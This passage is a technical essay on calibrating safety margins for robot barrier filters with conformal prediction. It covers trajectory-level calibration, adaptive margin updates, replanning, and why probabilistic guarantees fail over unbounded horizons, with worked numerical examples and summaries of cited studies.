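Suppose a loose sensor affects one mission in six. On such a mission exactly six of the 100 steps are misses, at random times, and on the other missions there are none. The miss rate at any given step is 1/6 × 6/100, or exactly 1%. If the first miss comes at step 40, five more will follow in the remaining 60 steps, so the chance of a miss at step 41 is 5/60, or 8.3%. The expected loss at that step is 0.083, but the reserve in W shrinks by only 0.01. W is therefore expected to rise by 0.073, so it is not a supermartingale.

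The robot leaves the safe set whenever a mission has a loose sensor, so its exit probability is 16.7%. Freedman's bound of 1.7% is too low by a factor of about ten.

Ville's 60% is still correct in this example, but the reason has nothing to do with martingales. If covered steps never bring the robot closer, it can only leave the safe set when its total loss exceeds h_0. The average total loss is at most αLT, even under marginal coverage, because averages add up regardless of dependence. By Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity exceeds x with a probability of at most its average divided by x,

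P(exit within T steps) ≤ αLT/h_0.

This gives a bound of 20%, or 16.7% if the designer uses the fact that an exit takes six misses. The loose sensor reaches the 16.7% bound exactly, so marginal coverage alone cannot guarantee a lower one.

Once a bound counts recovery, marginal coverage is not enough even for Ville's inequality. Suppose each covered step now raises h by 1/99, up to the ceiling of 10. If the chance of a miss is 1% after every history, gains and losses cancel on average below the ceiling. At the ceiling, the expected next value is 9.99, so the proportional condition holds with a = 0.999. Ville's inequality then limits the exit probability over 1,100 steps to 83%. But suppose the robot drives laps of 1,100 steps from a random starting point, and 11 consecutive steps of each lap are wet and cause misses. The chance of a miss at any given step is still 1%, because the starting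 point is random. But the wet stretch lowers h by 11, which is more than its maximum of 10, so the robot leaves the safe set in over 99% of missions.

Even independent errors violate the requirement if the robot keeps one calibration set, because each miss then raises the chance of the next. With 99 calibration errors, the exact probability of six or more misses in 50 steps is 0.12%, averaged over calibration sets, while Freedman's bound for a 1% miss rate is 0.08%. In the hour-long mission with 41,000 errors, the average risk is 1.02% instead of the guaranteed 1%. The excess is this small only because Freedman's bound is loose. The risk would be 0.03% if the miss rate were known to be 2.4 × 10⁻⁵.

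If the errors are independent, the designer can fix this with a high-confidence calibration. When q is the largest of 459 errors, the true miss rate is at most 1% with 99% confidence. If the miss rate is within that limit, the chance of a miss is at most 1% after every history, and Freedman's bound applies. Adding the 1% chance that calibration leaves the miss rate above 1% gives an exit probability of at most 2.7% over 100 steps.

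If errors depend on each other, the designer needs to know how. Suppose the overall miss rate is 1%, but a miss follows a miss half the time. The highest chance of a miss after any history is then 50%, so c would have to be 0.5, and both bounds would reach 1 after ten steps.

A better function avoids this. Let g_k equal h_k, minus 0.98 if the last step was a miss. After a covered step, there is a 0.505% chance of a miss, which lowers g by 1.98, so the expected loss is 0.01. After a miss, g falls by 1 or rises by 0.98 with equal probability, so the expected loss is again 0.01. Since g is never above h, g is also negative at an exit, and Ville's inequality gives the same bound of 0.60 for 100 steps as it did without clustering. The 0.98 penalty accounts for the misses likely to follow as soon as the first one occurs. But to calculate it, the designer needs the chance that one miss follows another,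 which marginal coverage does not determine.

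## Calibrating on whole trajectories

Freedman's bound needs a limit on the size of a miss and a limit on its probability after every history, and marginal coverage supplies neither. A designer can avoid both by changing what counts as one data point. Instead of recording errors step by step, the designer drives n complete runs of H steps each and keeps only the worst error of each run,

s = max(e_0, e_1, …, e_{H−1}).

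The margin q is then the ⌈(1 − δ)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the n run scores. If the next run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, its worst error is at most q with probability at least 1 − δ. A run whose worst error is at most q has no misses, so the robot stays in the safe set throughout. This method, called trajectory-level calibration, needs no union bound, and the errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, because only the runs have to be exchangeable.

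In the imaginary warehouse with a wet spot on every lap, calibrating on single steps at α = 1% can give a margin too small for the wet spot, and then every run of 100 steps has a miss. Every run crosses the wet spot, so every run score includes it, and calibrating on run scores makes q large enough to cover it.

In the warehouse where condensation covers the floor on one day in a hundred, calibrating on whole runs can give a smaller margin than the union bound. If each run is a day, and the designer records 999 days and permits a 2% risk per day, the rule leaves the 19 worst days above q. Only about ten days are wet, so q normally only has to cover errors on a dry floor. If the designer instead uses the union bound and splits the 2% over the steps of a day, the rule leaves fewer than 20 single errors above q. One wet day has hundreds of thousands of large errors, so q has to cover errors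 on a wet floor too.

For a one-hour mission with a 1% risk, trajectory-level calibration needs only 99 runs. Each run lasts an hour, so the total driving time is about the same as with the union bound, but the designer no longer has to treat neighbouring steps as separate data points.

Mission length still affects the margin because longer runs have larger worst errors. If the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the largest error across 99 runs is typically about 8.5 cm for one-minute runs and 10 cm for one-hour runs.

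### The conformally robust barrier theorem

Hsu and Tsukamoto prove this kind of guarantee in continuous time, where the union bound fails. The state really changes at the rate f(x, u), where u is the action, and the model predicts the rate f̂(x, u). A run's score is the largest value of ‖f − f̂‖ at any moment up to the horizon H. The filter accepts only actions with

∇h·f̂(x, u) − ‖∇h‖·q ≥ −γ·h(x).

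Here ∇h is the gradient of h, so ∇h·f̂ is the predicted rate at which the safety distance changes. A model error of size q can reduce that rate by at most ‖∇h‖·q. The decay rate γ replaces the contraction factor a, with a = e^(−γτ) over a step of τ seconds. At ten steps a second, a = 0.9 corresponds to γ ≈ 1.05 per second.

The function h is a conformally robust control barrier function if every state has an acceptable action for every q that calibration might return. This is a strong requirement, since a robot with limited motors can't meet it if q can be arbitrarily large.

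For the proof, take a run whose score is at most q. The true rate of change of h is the predicted rate plus the contribution of the model error, which is at least −‖∇h‖·‖f − f̂‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Combining this with the filter's condition gives

dh/dt ≥ −γh + ‖∇h‖·(q − ‖f − f̂‖).

The last term is never negative during this run, so dh/dt ≥ −γh. It follows that e^(γt)·h never decreases, and therefore

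h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−γt)·h(x(0)) ≥ 0 for every t up to H.

The only probabilistic part of the argument is the claim that the run's score is at most q with probability at least 1 − δ. The rest is the continuous version of the earlier induction. It also covers the time between steps if the controller adjusts its action continuously, which a digital controller only approximates.

When errors are recorded every Δt seconds, the largest error may occur between recordings. To account for this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add L·Δt to the largest recorded error, where L is the fastest rate at which the error can change. The designer has to know L or an upper bound on it.

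A neural network trained to serve as h often violates the barrier condition slightly. For this case, Hsu and Tsukamoto drive a second set of runs, record the worst violation in each, and calibrate a limit v on it with risk δ′. With probability at least 1 − δ − δ′, h then stays above

e^(−γt)·h(x(0)) − v·(1 − e^(−γt))/γ.

This can be negative, so safety follows only for runs that start far enough inside the safe set.

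In one simulation, a car with a target speed of 20 m/s follows another at 15 m/s and must stay at least one second behind it. With a five-second horizon and δ = 5%, all 30 test runs stayed in the safe set, while the same filter without a margin let the car leave it. A second car had to steer around an obstacle for ten seconds with δ = 10%, and only the filter with the margin prevented collisions. The comparison shows that the margin matters, but 30 runs are too few to confirm that the exit probability is at most 5%. Even if it were 9%, there would be about a 1 in 17 chance of seeing no exits in 30 runs.

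The theorem covers only the horizon of the calibration runs. To cover a sixth second, the designer has to record longer runs and compute a new margin.

### Different margins for different steps

The plain maximum gives every step the same margin, which suits a filter that always predicts one step ahead. But a planner that predicts many steps from one starting point usually makes larger errors at later steps, so the first step gets a margin as large as the last one needs.

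A method by Cleaveland and colleagues, which *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* describes and uses, gives each step a weight. The score of a run becomes

s = max(w_1·e_1, …, w_H·e_H),

where e_k is now the size of the error k steps ahead and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The designer chooses the weights that make the (1 − δ)-quantile of s as small as possible on one set of runs, then calibrates q on another. The margin at step k is q/w_k.

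Suppose a forecast covers three steps and its errors are always in the ratio 1:2:6. If the last error has a 90th percentile of 6 cm, the plain maximum gives all three steps a margin of 6 cm. The best weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which make the three weighted errors equal. The largest weighted error, s, then has a 90th percentile of 0.6 cm, and dividing this by each weight gives margins of 1, 2 and 6 cm. All three margins hold together with 90% probability, as they do with the plain maximum.

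### Certifying a controller over a finite horizon

The conformal reachability study applies this score and the union bound to neural-network controllers in seven simulated tasks. A learned model predicts the next K states from a given start. The researchers put a conformal region around each predicted state and count the start as verified if no region touches an unsafe state. They calibrate the regions on 1,000 trajectories, so that a new trajectory has at most a 10% chance of leaving its regions at some step. Then they check 2,000 new starts.

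The lower bound on the probability of a safe run is the verified share of starts minus 3 percentage points for sampling error, with the result multiplied by 0.9 for the conformal regions and by 0.95 for the confidence in the sample. Even if all 2,000 starts pass, the bound is only 83%.

In the cart-pole task, the controller trained for verifiability had useful guarantees up to at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the five baseline methods had any beyond 20 steps (one second). In some drone tasks, baselines also passed verification at long horizons, but only because the drone had learned to stay roughly where it was.

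Multiplying by 0.9 assumes 90% coverage from every fixed start, which marginal coverage does not guarantee, because the trajectories that leave their regions might all begin at verified starts. With marginal coverage, the designer can instead subtract 10 percentage points, and another 5 for the confidence in the sample. This lowers the best possible bound only from 83% to 82% when nearly all starts are verified, but from 40% to 32% when half are.

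In most tasks the weighted score and the union bound gave nearly the same guarantees, and in one drone task the union bound did better. The researchers attribute this to their regions having similar widths at every step, which made the best weights almost equal. They say almost equal weights correspond to the union bound.

This seems incomplete, because equal weights give the plain maximum, which can be much tighter than the union bound. At 50 steps, the union bound sets each region's width to the second-largest of 1,000 errors. The weighted score uses 100 trajectories to choose the weights and can leave 89 of the other 900 outside their regions. The two methods give similar widths if errors at different steps are nearly independent, but not if a few bad trajectories have large errors throughout. The results may also agree because the tasks leave so much room that the exact width hardly matters.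 Beyond 100 steps, 1,000 trajectories would be too few for the union bound, and its regions would become infinite.

### When the margin changes the errors

The reachability study uses its calibrated regions only to check a finished controller. In Hsu and Tsukamoto's method, the controller uses the margin to choose its actions, so changing the margin also changes the errors. Hsu and Tsukamoto allow the calibration runs to use other controllers but assume all the scores are exchangeable. The example by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues in which the model has the direction of motion backwards shows how badly this assumption can fail.

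The state x is a single number, the safe set is x ≥ 0, and h(x) = x. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)·u, so the size of the error is (2 + x)·|u|. Runs start at a random point between 0 and 1 and last two seconds.

The calibration runs use the constant action u = −0.3. In reality this increases x, so every run is safe. The error is largest at the end of each run, where it lies between 0.85 and 1.39, depending on the start. The 90th percentile is

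q = 0.3·(1 + 1.9·e^0.6) ≈ 1.34.

With γ = 0.5, the filter now requires u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x, so it replaces the action −0.3 with one between 0.84 and 1.34. This would increase x if the model were right, but x actually falls at a rate of at least 1.34. The model error is at least 2.5 from the start, nearly twice the margin. Every run leaves the safe set within 0.65 seconds, even though the calibration was supposed to give a 90% chance of safety.

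Recalibrating with the new controller makes things worse. When a run crosses x = 0, the filter applies u = q, and the error there is 2q. Every run score is therefore at least twice the current margin, so each recalibration at least doubles the margin. The larger margin drives the robot out faster.

Hsu and Tsukamoto suggest handling differences between calibration and deployment by giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new one. The guaranteed probability then falls by an amount that depends on how much the score distributions differ. Here the distributions do not overlap, so any weights that keep the margin finite reduce the guaranteed probability to zero.

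A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, and ordinary testing would find it. But the same mechanism appeared in a more realistic simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, in which a quadcopter had to fly between columns. Large margins made the quadcopter brake sharply as it approached places the filter did not allow, and the model was least accurate during sharp braking. With a margin from a single calibration, the quadcopter got stuck.

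### Updating the margin in episodes

Their remedy is to change the margin in small steps and account for the effect of each one. In episode j, the robot uses the margin q_j, and the designer records the scores of new runs. Let s_j be the conformal quantile of these scores. This quantile is valid for the controller that uses q_j, but the next controller will use q_{j+1}.

Suppose that changing the margin by some amount changes the score of a run from any given start by at most κ times that amount. This is the shift budget. The next margin is then valid if

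q_{j+1} ≥ s_j + κ·|q_{j+1} − q_j|.

This holds because, when both controllers start from the same state, the new run's score exceeds the old run's by at most κ·|q_{j+1} − q_j|. The new score can therefore exceed q_{j+1} only if the old score exceeds s_j, which happens with probability at most δ.

For κ < 1, the smallest valid next margin is (s_j + κq_j)/(1 + κ) if the measured quantile s_j is below the present margin q_j, and (s_j − κq_j)/(1 − κ) otherwise. With κ = 0.3 and a present margin of 5 cm, a measured quantile of 4 cm gives a next margin of 4.23 cm, and one of 6 cm gives 6.43 cm.

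κ is hard to find. It is the product of two sensitivities: how much the action changes with the margin, and how much the worst error of a run changes with the action. The general bound on the second grows exponentially with the horizon, because two runs with slightly different actions can drift further apart over time. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore suggest estimating it from data for long horizons, which lowers the confidence somewhat. They prove that the margins settle near a stable value if κ is below 1/3. In the example with the wrong sign, κ is at least 2, so the method does not apply.

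The test used the simulated maze with 17 obstacles, 12-second runs, δ = 10%, κ = 0.3 and 200 calibration runs in each of 20 episodes. Without a margin, 73.8% of runs collided. The table shows how the other methods performed in the last episode.

| Method | Margin | Runs without a miss | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate every episode, no shift budget | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
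| Recalibrate with the shift budget | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

The margins differ by only 6%, yet the share of runs without a miss rises from two thirds to nearly all. Only the method with the shift budget met the 90% target. The budget is probably not the only reason, since the method also requires 95% confidence in each calibration. Its formula therefore takes the 198th smallest of 200 scores instead of the usual 181st. Every run was safe with all three margins, so the experiment shows that the method restores coverage, but not that it prevents collisions.

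*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* avoids the problem by calibrating twice. The researchers first calibrate the rule for when a backup controller takes over, and acknowledge that this rule can change which states the system visits. They then freeze the whole controller, use it for new runs, and record the lowest value of h in each.

These new runs are exchangeable with later ones from the same distribution of starts, because the controller no longer changes. There is therefore at most a 1% probability that 99 test runs are all safe and the next one is not, whatever the model or the barrier function. But if a test run fails and the designer changes the controller, the designer needs a new set of runs to certify it.

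### Repeated missions

Robots usually make more than one run. If each run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability that all N runs are safe is calculated as before, with runs in place of steps.

Suppose the designer calibrates on 99 one-minute runs with δ = 1% and then uses the robot for an hour, or 60 runs. By the union bound, the probability that no run has a miss is at least 40%. If each run independently has a 1% chance of a miss, the probability is 55%. If all 159 runs are exchangeable, it is 99/159, or 62%, because the runs share one margin. Over ten hours, these figures fall to 0, 0.24% and 14%.

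To keep the risk for the hour at 1%, the union bound requires δ = 0.01/60 for each one-minute run, which takes 5,999 calibration runs. That is about 100 hours of driving, nearly the same as 99 one-hour runs. Without further assumptions, dividing the mission into shorter runs doesn't reduce the total driving time for calibration.

Chaining runs can also break exchangeability, because each calibration run starts from a chosen distribution of states, while the second minute of a real mission starts wherever the first ended. The barrier condition lets the robot end a run very close to the edge of the safe set, where it may behave differently from a robot that starts two metres away. The runs are exchangeable only if the robot returns to a fresh starting state each time, or if the calibration runs begin in the same way as the later parts of a mission.

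### Replanning at every step

Many robots use model predictive control, which means they plan H steps ahead, carry out only the first step, and then plan again from the new state. If every plan comes with a guarantee for its own horizon, the robot always has a valid guarantee for the next H steps, which is easy to mistake for a guarantee that covers the whole mission.

Suppose a robot plans two seconds ahead, or 20 steps, and has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaving the safe set at each step. At every step, it has a 99% chance of staying safe for the next two seconds, but its chance of staying safe for an hour is 0.99^1800, or about one in 70 million.

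Calafiore (2026), in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates*, separates the two kinds of claim carefully. The method is for linear systems with additive disturbances. The planner computes a path as if there were no disturbances, and a fixed feedback rule pulls the real system back towards it. The error between the two follows

e_{t+1} = A_K·e_t + w_t,

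where e_t is now the difference in the state, w_t is the disturbance and A_K is a fixed matrix. Calafiore calibrates a tube on complete error trajectories of H steps and tightens the planner's constraints by the tube's width at each step.

In this setting, the plan affects the errors only if the disturbances depend on where the robot goes. Otherwise, the designer can compute the errors that the controller will meet by running recorded disturbances through the formula, which avoids the circularity of the conformal barrier filter. Calafiore warns that this method does not extend easily to nonlinear systems, where the error may depend strongly on the planned path.

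The claim is that a new error trajectory stays in the tube over one horizon with high probability. If it does, all states and inputs satisfy their constraints together. The planner will also have an acceptable plan at the next step, because it can shift the old plan forward by one step and add a final action.

For the closed loop, Calafiore applies the union bound to the planner's updates. If each update has a risk ε that an error trajectory leaves the tube, the total risk over M updates is at most Mε. At ten updates a second, even with ε = 0.1%, this bound reaches 100% after 100 seconds and no longer guarantees anything.

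To keep the risk for an hour at 1%, calibration needs about 3.6 million error trajectories, the same as the number of single errors that the union bound over steps required. Each trajectory lasts two seconds, so recording them without overlap would take 2,000 hours. Most of this requirement comes from double counting, because neighbouring horizons share 19 of their 20 steps. If the robot instead carried out each plan in full before making the next, the hour would have 1,800 updates. Calibration would then need 180,000 trajectories, or 100 hours of recordings, but the robot could not revise its plan for two seconds at a time.

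For a mission with no end, the sum of the risks has no limit. Calafiore says that the method does not certify safety over an infinite horizon unless the designer adds a deterministic robust backup.

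## Online adjustment of the margin and the average miss rate

All the calibration methods above need the mission's errors to resemble those in the calibration data. If a wheel wears down or the floor becomes slippery, a margin from old data can be too small for the rest of the mission. Adaptive conformal inference avoids this requirement by changing the margin after every step. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method for forecasting, and designers of safety filters have since adopted it. Its guarantee holds for any sequence of errors but applies only to the average miss rate.

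### The update rule

The simplest version, which Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) analyse in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, adjusts the margin directly. Let q_k be the margin at step k, and let m_k be 1 if that step is a miss and 0 otherwise. Then

q_{k+1} = q_k + η·(m_k − α),

where the step size η sets how strongly the margin reacts. With α = 1% and η = 1 cm, each miss widens the margin by 0.99 cm and each covered step narrows it by 0.01 cm, so 99 covered steps undo one miss.

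To derive the guarantee, add up the updates of all T steps. The margins in between cancel (mathematicians call this telescoping), which leaves

q_T − q_0 = η·(M − αT),

where M is the number of misses. Dividing by ηT gives

M/T − α = (q_T − q_0)/(ηT).

The right-hand side shrinks like 1/T as long as the margin stays within fixed limits. Suppose that no error exceeds E, and count negative errors as zero because they are harmless. When the margin is at E or above, no step can be a miss, so the margin falls. When it is below zero, every step counts as a miss, so it rises. One update can carry the margin past these limits by at most η(1 − α) at the top and ηα at the bottom. The margin therefore stays in a range of width E + η, and

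|M/T − α| ≤ (E + η)/(ηT).

This proof involves no probability, so it holds even if the errors depend on each other or on the robot's actions, or if an adversary chooses them. For a robot with q_0 = 5 cm and E = 30 cm, the number of misses in an hour is always between 355 and 385.

The original version by Gibbs and Candès adjusts the level α_k instead, and sets the margin to the (1 − α_k)-quantile of past errors. If α_k falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite. With α = 1% and the step size of 0.005 from their experiments, three misses in a row are enough to make the margin infinite for about ten seconds. The number of misses can never exceed αT by more than three, but only because the filter rejects every action while the margin is infinite.

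### When the errors drift

Suppose the robot always pushes as close to the obstacle as the filter allows. It rests at 50 cm with a margin of 5 cm when a worn wheel makes the model start overpredicting by 6 cm at every step. With a fixed margin, every step is a miss, and the robot hits the obstacle in less than two seconds. With the adaptive rule, the first two steps are misses and the margin grows to 6.98 cm. After that, about one step in a hundred is a miss, by a tenth of a millimetre. The robot comes within a centimetre of the obstacle but never touches it.

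Gibbs and Candès found a similar benefit in real data. They predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a coverage target of 90%, and showed four for which a fixed level's coverage over two-year windows strayed far from that target, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage varied no more than it would if misses were independent. Their later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), also bounds coverage errors over shorter periods, provided that coverage changes smoothly with the level.

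### The same miss rate with and without a crash

The share of misses tends to α, which is above zero, so the misses never stop. A better model doesn't change this, because the margin keeps narrowing until an error exceeds it. (With a perfect model, the margin falls below zero and the rule counts errors of zero as misses. Stopping the margin at zero avoids this and keeps the upper limit on misses.) Suppose each miss has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the robot out of the safe set, whatever has happened before. The probability that the robot has left the safe set is then at least 30% after an hour and 97% after ten hours, and it tends to 100%, while the miss rate stays at 1%.

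The rule also treats harmless and fatal misses alike. For example, consider two error sequences of 2,600 steps, or a little over four minutes. Both start with the robot at 50 cm and a margin of 5 cm, with η = 1 cm.

In the first sequence, the error is 5 cm at every hundredth step and zero otherwise. The margin narrows to 4.01 cm before each miss and then returns to 5 cm. The robot stays at least 36 cm from the obstacle.

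In the second, the forklift from the earlier example keeps driving towards the robot, so the error is 30 cm for 26 steps in a row and then zero for 2,574 steps. The first miss again leaves a distance of 20 cm. The margin then widens to only 5.99 cm, so the second miss causes a collision. The margin passes 30 cm only after all 26 misses.

Each sequence has 26 misses, a miss rate of exactly 1%, and ends with a margin of 5 cm. Repeating either sequence forever keeps the rate at 1%.

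With a step size of η = 26 cm, the margin would exceed 30 cm after the first miss, and the robot could escape if it can reverse at about 3 m/s. But every ordinary miss would add more than 2.5 m to the distance at which the robot stops. Gibbs and Candès describe this as a trade-off between adaptability and stability. No step size helps if the first miss is large enough to cause a collision, because the rule adjusts the margin only after a miss.

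A method can achieve the right average miss rate without using any data. For a 1% target, it can set an infinite margin on 99 of every 100 steps and a margin below every possible error on the remaining step. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, object to long-run guarantees for this reason. They assume independent errors and design a method that keeps coverage close to the target at individual steps by detecting drift and updating its calibration data.

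Forcing the share of misses towards α also makes per-step coverage less accurate when the errors are independent and nothing drifts. With an ideal fixed margin, the number of misses in ten hours would have a standard deviation of about 60. The adaptive rule keeps the number within a range of about 30, so it has to make misses more likely after a long stretch without one. This violates the condition behind Freedman's bound, that the chance of a miss is at most α after every history. Gui and colleagues prove that a method can keep the share of misses within order 1/√T of α and still match the per-step accuracy of split conformal prediction, up to a constant factor. Any faster rate reduces that accuracy, and the constant-step rule's 1/T rate is the extreme case.

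*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies limits on the number of misses at every moment of a deployment, because a long-run guarantee can allow a failure before anyone can correct it. Even these limits may be too loose for a robot. If the limit after k steps is αk with α = 1%, the robot can still have three misses in a row at steps 298 to 300.

### Filters with an adaptive margin

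*Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2024) adds an adaptive margin to the barrier condition of a controller that plans H steps ahead. Its lower bound on the probability of safety, averaged over those steps, is 1 − α − (α + η)/(Hη). With the paper's usual values of H = 8 and α = 5%, this is below 82.5% for every step size η. The controller did better in simulations than the bound suggests, avoiding collisions with up to 30 robots and random motion noise, while an ordinary barrier filter led to collisions.

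Huriot and colleagues use the method to decide when a backup controller should take over. A neural network scores the safety of each state from camera images. Before the task controller acts, the filter predicts the score that would follow from its action and subtracts a margin based on past prediction errors. If the result is too low, a learned backup policy takes over, so the robot still has an action to take when the margin is infinite.

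By their theorem, the filter's lower bound on the next score holds on at least a fraction 1 − α of steps, up to an error of order 1/T. In the long run, the task controller's actions therefore bring the score below the threshold on at most a fraction α of steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft safety guarantee. They state that the method doesn't certify the backup policy as safe and doesn't prevent every action that leads to a negative score. The score is also learned, so a state with a good score may still be dangerous.

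In their first experiment, with α set to 20%, a simulated car had to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles. The table shows how many of the roughly 600 steps in each run had a score below the threshold, averaged over 16 runs.

| Random disturbance | Task controller alone | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
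| Speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The adaptive filter did best in every case, but the theorem doesn't explain the low numbers, since it would have allowed about 120 such steps per run.

The second experiment consisted of 25 runs of 1,000 steps on a harder simulated course with fixed and movable obstacles. The score was negative on 287 steps per run with the task controller alone and on 140 with a fixed threshold. With the adaptive threshold, it was negative on 54 steps for α = 50% and on 20 for α = 10%. Both filters reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 to 1.3 with the adaptive one.

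### Adjusting decisions instead of margins

Conformal decision theory applies the same update to the robot's behaviour. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use a number λ to control how aggressively the robot acts, and update it by

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + η·(ε − ℓ_k),

where ℓ_k is the loss at step k, between 0 and 1, and ε is the target. High losses make the robot more cautious. By telescoping, the average loss is at most ε plus a term of order 1/T.

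The proof needs a lower limit on λ, so Lekeufack and colleagues assume that the robot is "eventually safe". This means that if λ stays below some value for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever the surroundings do. A prediction set can always meet this assumption by including every possible outcome, but for a robot, the designer has to know that a sufficiently cautious behaviour exists.

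Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, in which a simulated robot had to cross a busy area among recorded pedestrians. The target was an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person, which doesn't rule out a collision. The robot collided at the smallest of four step sizes. At the other three it crossed in 16 to 17 seconds and never came closer than 1.1 m to a pedestrian. A planner that used adaptive conformal inference with α = 1% took 25 to 27 seconds and collided in all three runs, one of which had a step size of zero. They attribute such collisions to prediction sets that either grew too slowly for the robot to swerve or grew so large that no path remained, in which case pedestrians walked into the stationary robot.

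Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, apply the approach to barrier filters by adding λ to the barrier condition. A positive λ loosens the condition and a negative one tightens it. The loss compares the condition the filter enforced, based on predicted pedestrian movements, with the one it should have enforced given the real movements. The loss lies between −1/2 and 1/2 and is positive if the enforced condition was too loose.

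Their theorem bounds the average loss, and they state that it doesn't guarantee collision avoidance. An overly strict step has a negative loss, which can cancel out a violation at another step. Also, even an enormous violation has a loss of less than 1/2.

The robot could still collide when the average loss was close to its target. In one scene from the same dataset, the average loss came within 0.014 of its target in all five runs. The robot had no collisions with targets of −0.4, −0.2 and 0.2, but it was in collision for 4 video frames with a target of 0 and for 18 with a target of 0.4. Without adaptation, it was in collision for 14 frames. Even with perfect predictions, it was in collision for 13, because it didn't follow the filter's speed commands exactly. In a second scene, with a target of −0.25, adaptation reduced the number of collision frames from 13 to between 2 and 6.

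### Giving severe misses more weight

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, criticise the standard rule for "severity-blindness", since it reacts to a near miss and a catastrophe in the same way. They replace m_k in the update of the level with

m_k·(1 + w·c_k),

where c_k measures how far the system is outside the safe set, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is a weight. With α = 10%, w = 100 and a step size of 0.01, an ordinary miss lowers the level by 0.009. A miss with a cost of 0.1 lowers it by 0.109, about twelve times as much.

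Telescoping again bounds the long-run average cost by α/w and the share of steps outside the safe set by α. The second bound relies on a strict filter that requires the predicted h to be at least q, which is the robust barrier condition with a = 0, so every step outside the safe set is a miss. With a = 0.9, a step outside the safe set is not necessarily a miss, because a robot that has left the set may need many covered steps to return.

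Wu and colleagues tested the rule on four simulated systems whose tasks were designed to conflict with safety. In one, a car in a valley had to move as fast as possible for 10,000 steps. The table shows the share of steps outside the safe set. It includes conformal PID, another adaptive method, as a second baseline.

| α | Standard adaptive rule | Conformal PID | Cost-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|
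| 50% | 23.37% | 22.77% | 4.85% |
| 10% | 5.98% | 5.90% | 1.53% |
| 1% | 0.89% | 0.71% | 0.30% |

All three methods stayed within the permitted share, and the cost-aware rule did much better than the others. Its best result was 0.30%, which is still 30 steps outside the safe set. If leaving the set means a collision, the mission ends at the first of those steps.

The guarantee assumes that the filter always has an acceptable action. Wu and colleagues suggest ensuring this with a recovery policy, such as emergency braking, that satisfies the constraints even under worst-case uncertainty. A designer who has such a policy can also make the robot brake as soon as a miss occurs. Whether this works depends on what the robot still has time to do after the first miss. With the worn wheel, the robot is still 44 cm from the obstacle, and stopping there prevents the collision. With the forklift, it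 has 20 cm left, and stopping doesn't help because the forklift keeps coming.

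## The gap to worst-case robust control

Unlike the probabilistic guarantees, the induction for the robust barrier condition covers a mission of any length, because it assumes that no error ever exceeds the margin. If errors are random, a guarantee for all time is possible only in a few special cases.

### Why persistent risk ends every run

Suppose that from every safe state, whatever the controller does, the chance of leaving the safe set at the next step is at least ε > 0. To survive k steps, the robot must first survive k − 1 steps. It is then in some safe state, and from there it stays safe with probability at most 1 − ε. So

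P(no exit in k steps) ≤ (1 − ε)·P(no exit in k − 1 steps),

and repeating this T times gives

P(no exit in T steps) ≤ (1 − ε)^T.

The right-hand side tends to zero as T grows. A run that stays safe forever must stay safe for every finite number of steps, so the probability of staying safe forever is zero. The upper bound (1 − ε)^T is the counterpart of the lower bound in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, which assumes a maximum risk at each step instead of a minimum.

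Cosner and colleagues give a simple example. The next state is x_{k+1} = u_k + d_k, where u_k is the action and d_k is Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The safe set is |x| < 1. The controller can set the average next state to any value, and the safest choice is u_k = 0. Even then, the noise takes the state out of the safe set with probability 2(1 − Φ(1)) = 31.7% at each step, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The chance of staying in the safe set for ten steps is 0.683^10, or 2.2%.

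A wider safe set postpones the exit but doesn't prevent it. The table assumes ten steps a second.

| Safe set | Exit chance per step | Mean time to exit | Chance of surviving an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| < 1 | 31.7% | 0.3 seconds | practically 0 |
| \|x\| < 3 | 0.27% | 37 seconds | practically 0 |
| \|x\| < 5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 48 hours | 98% |
| \|x\| < 7 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 1,200 years | 99.99999% |

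A robot that fails once in 1,200 years is safe enough for a warehouse, so the impossibility of all-time safety need not matter in practice. But the figures in the last two rows hold only if the noise is exactly Gaussian far into its tails. A conformal margin with a miss rate of 2.6 × 10⁻¹² would require about 390 billion error samples for calibration.

The same thing happens with any unbounded additive noise in a bounded safe set. Cosner and colleagues explain that the noise will eventually be large enough to force the system out in a single step.

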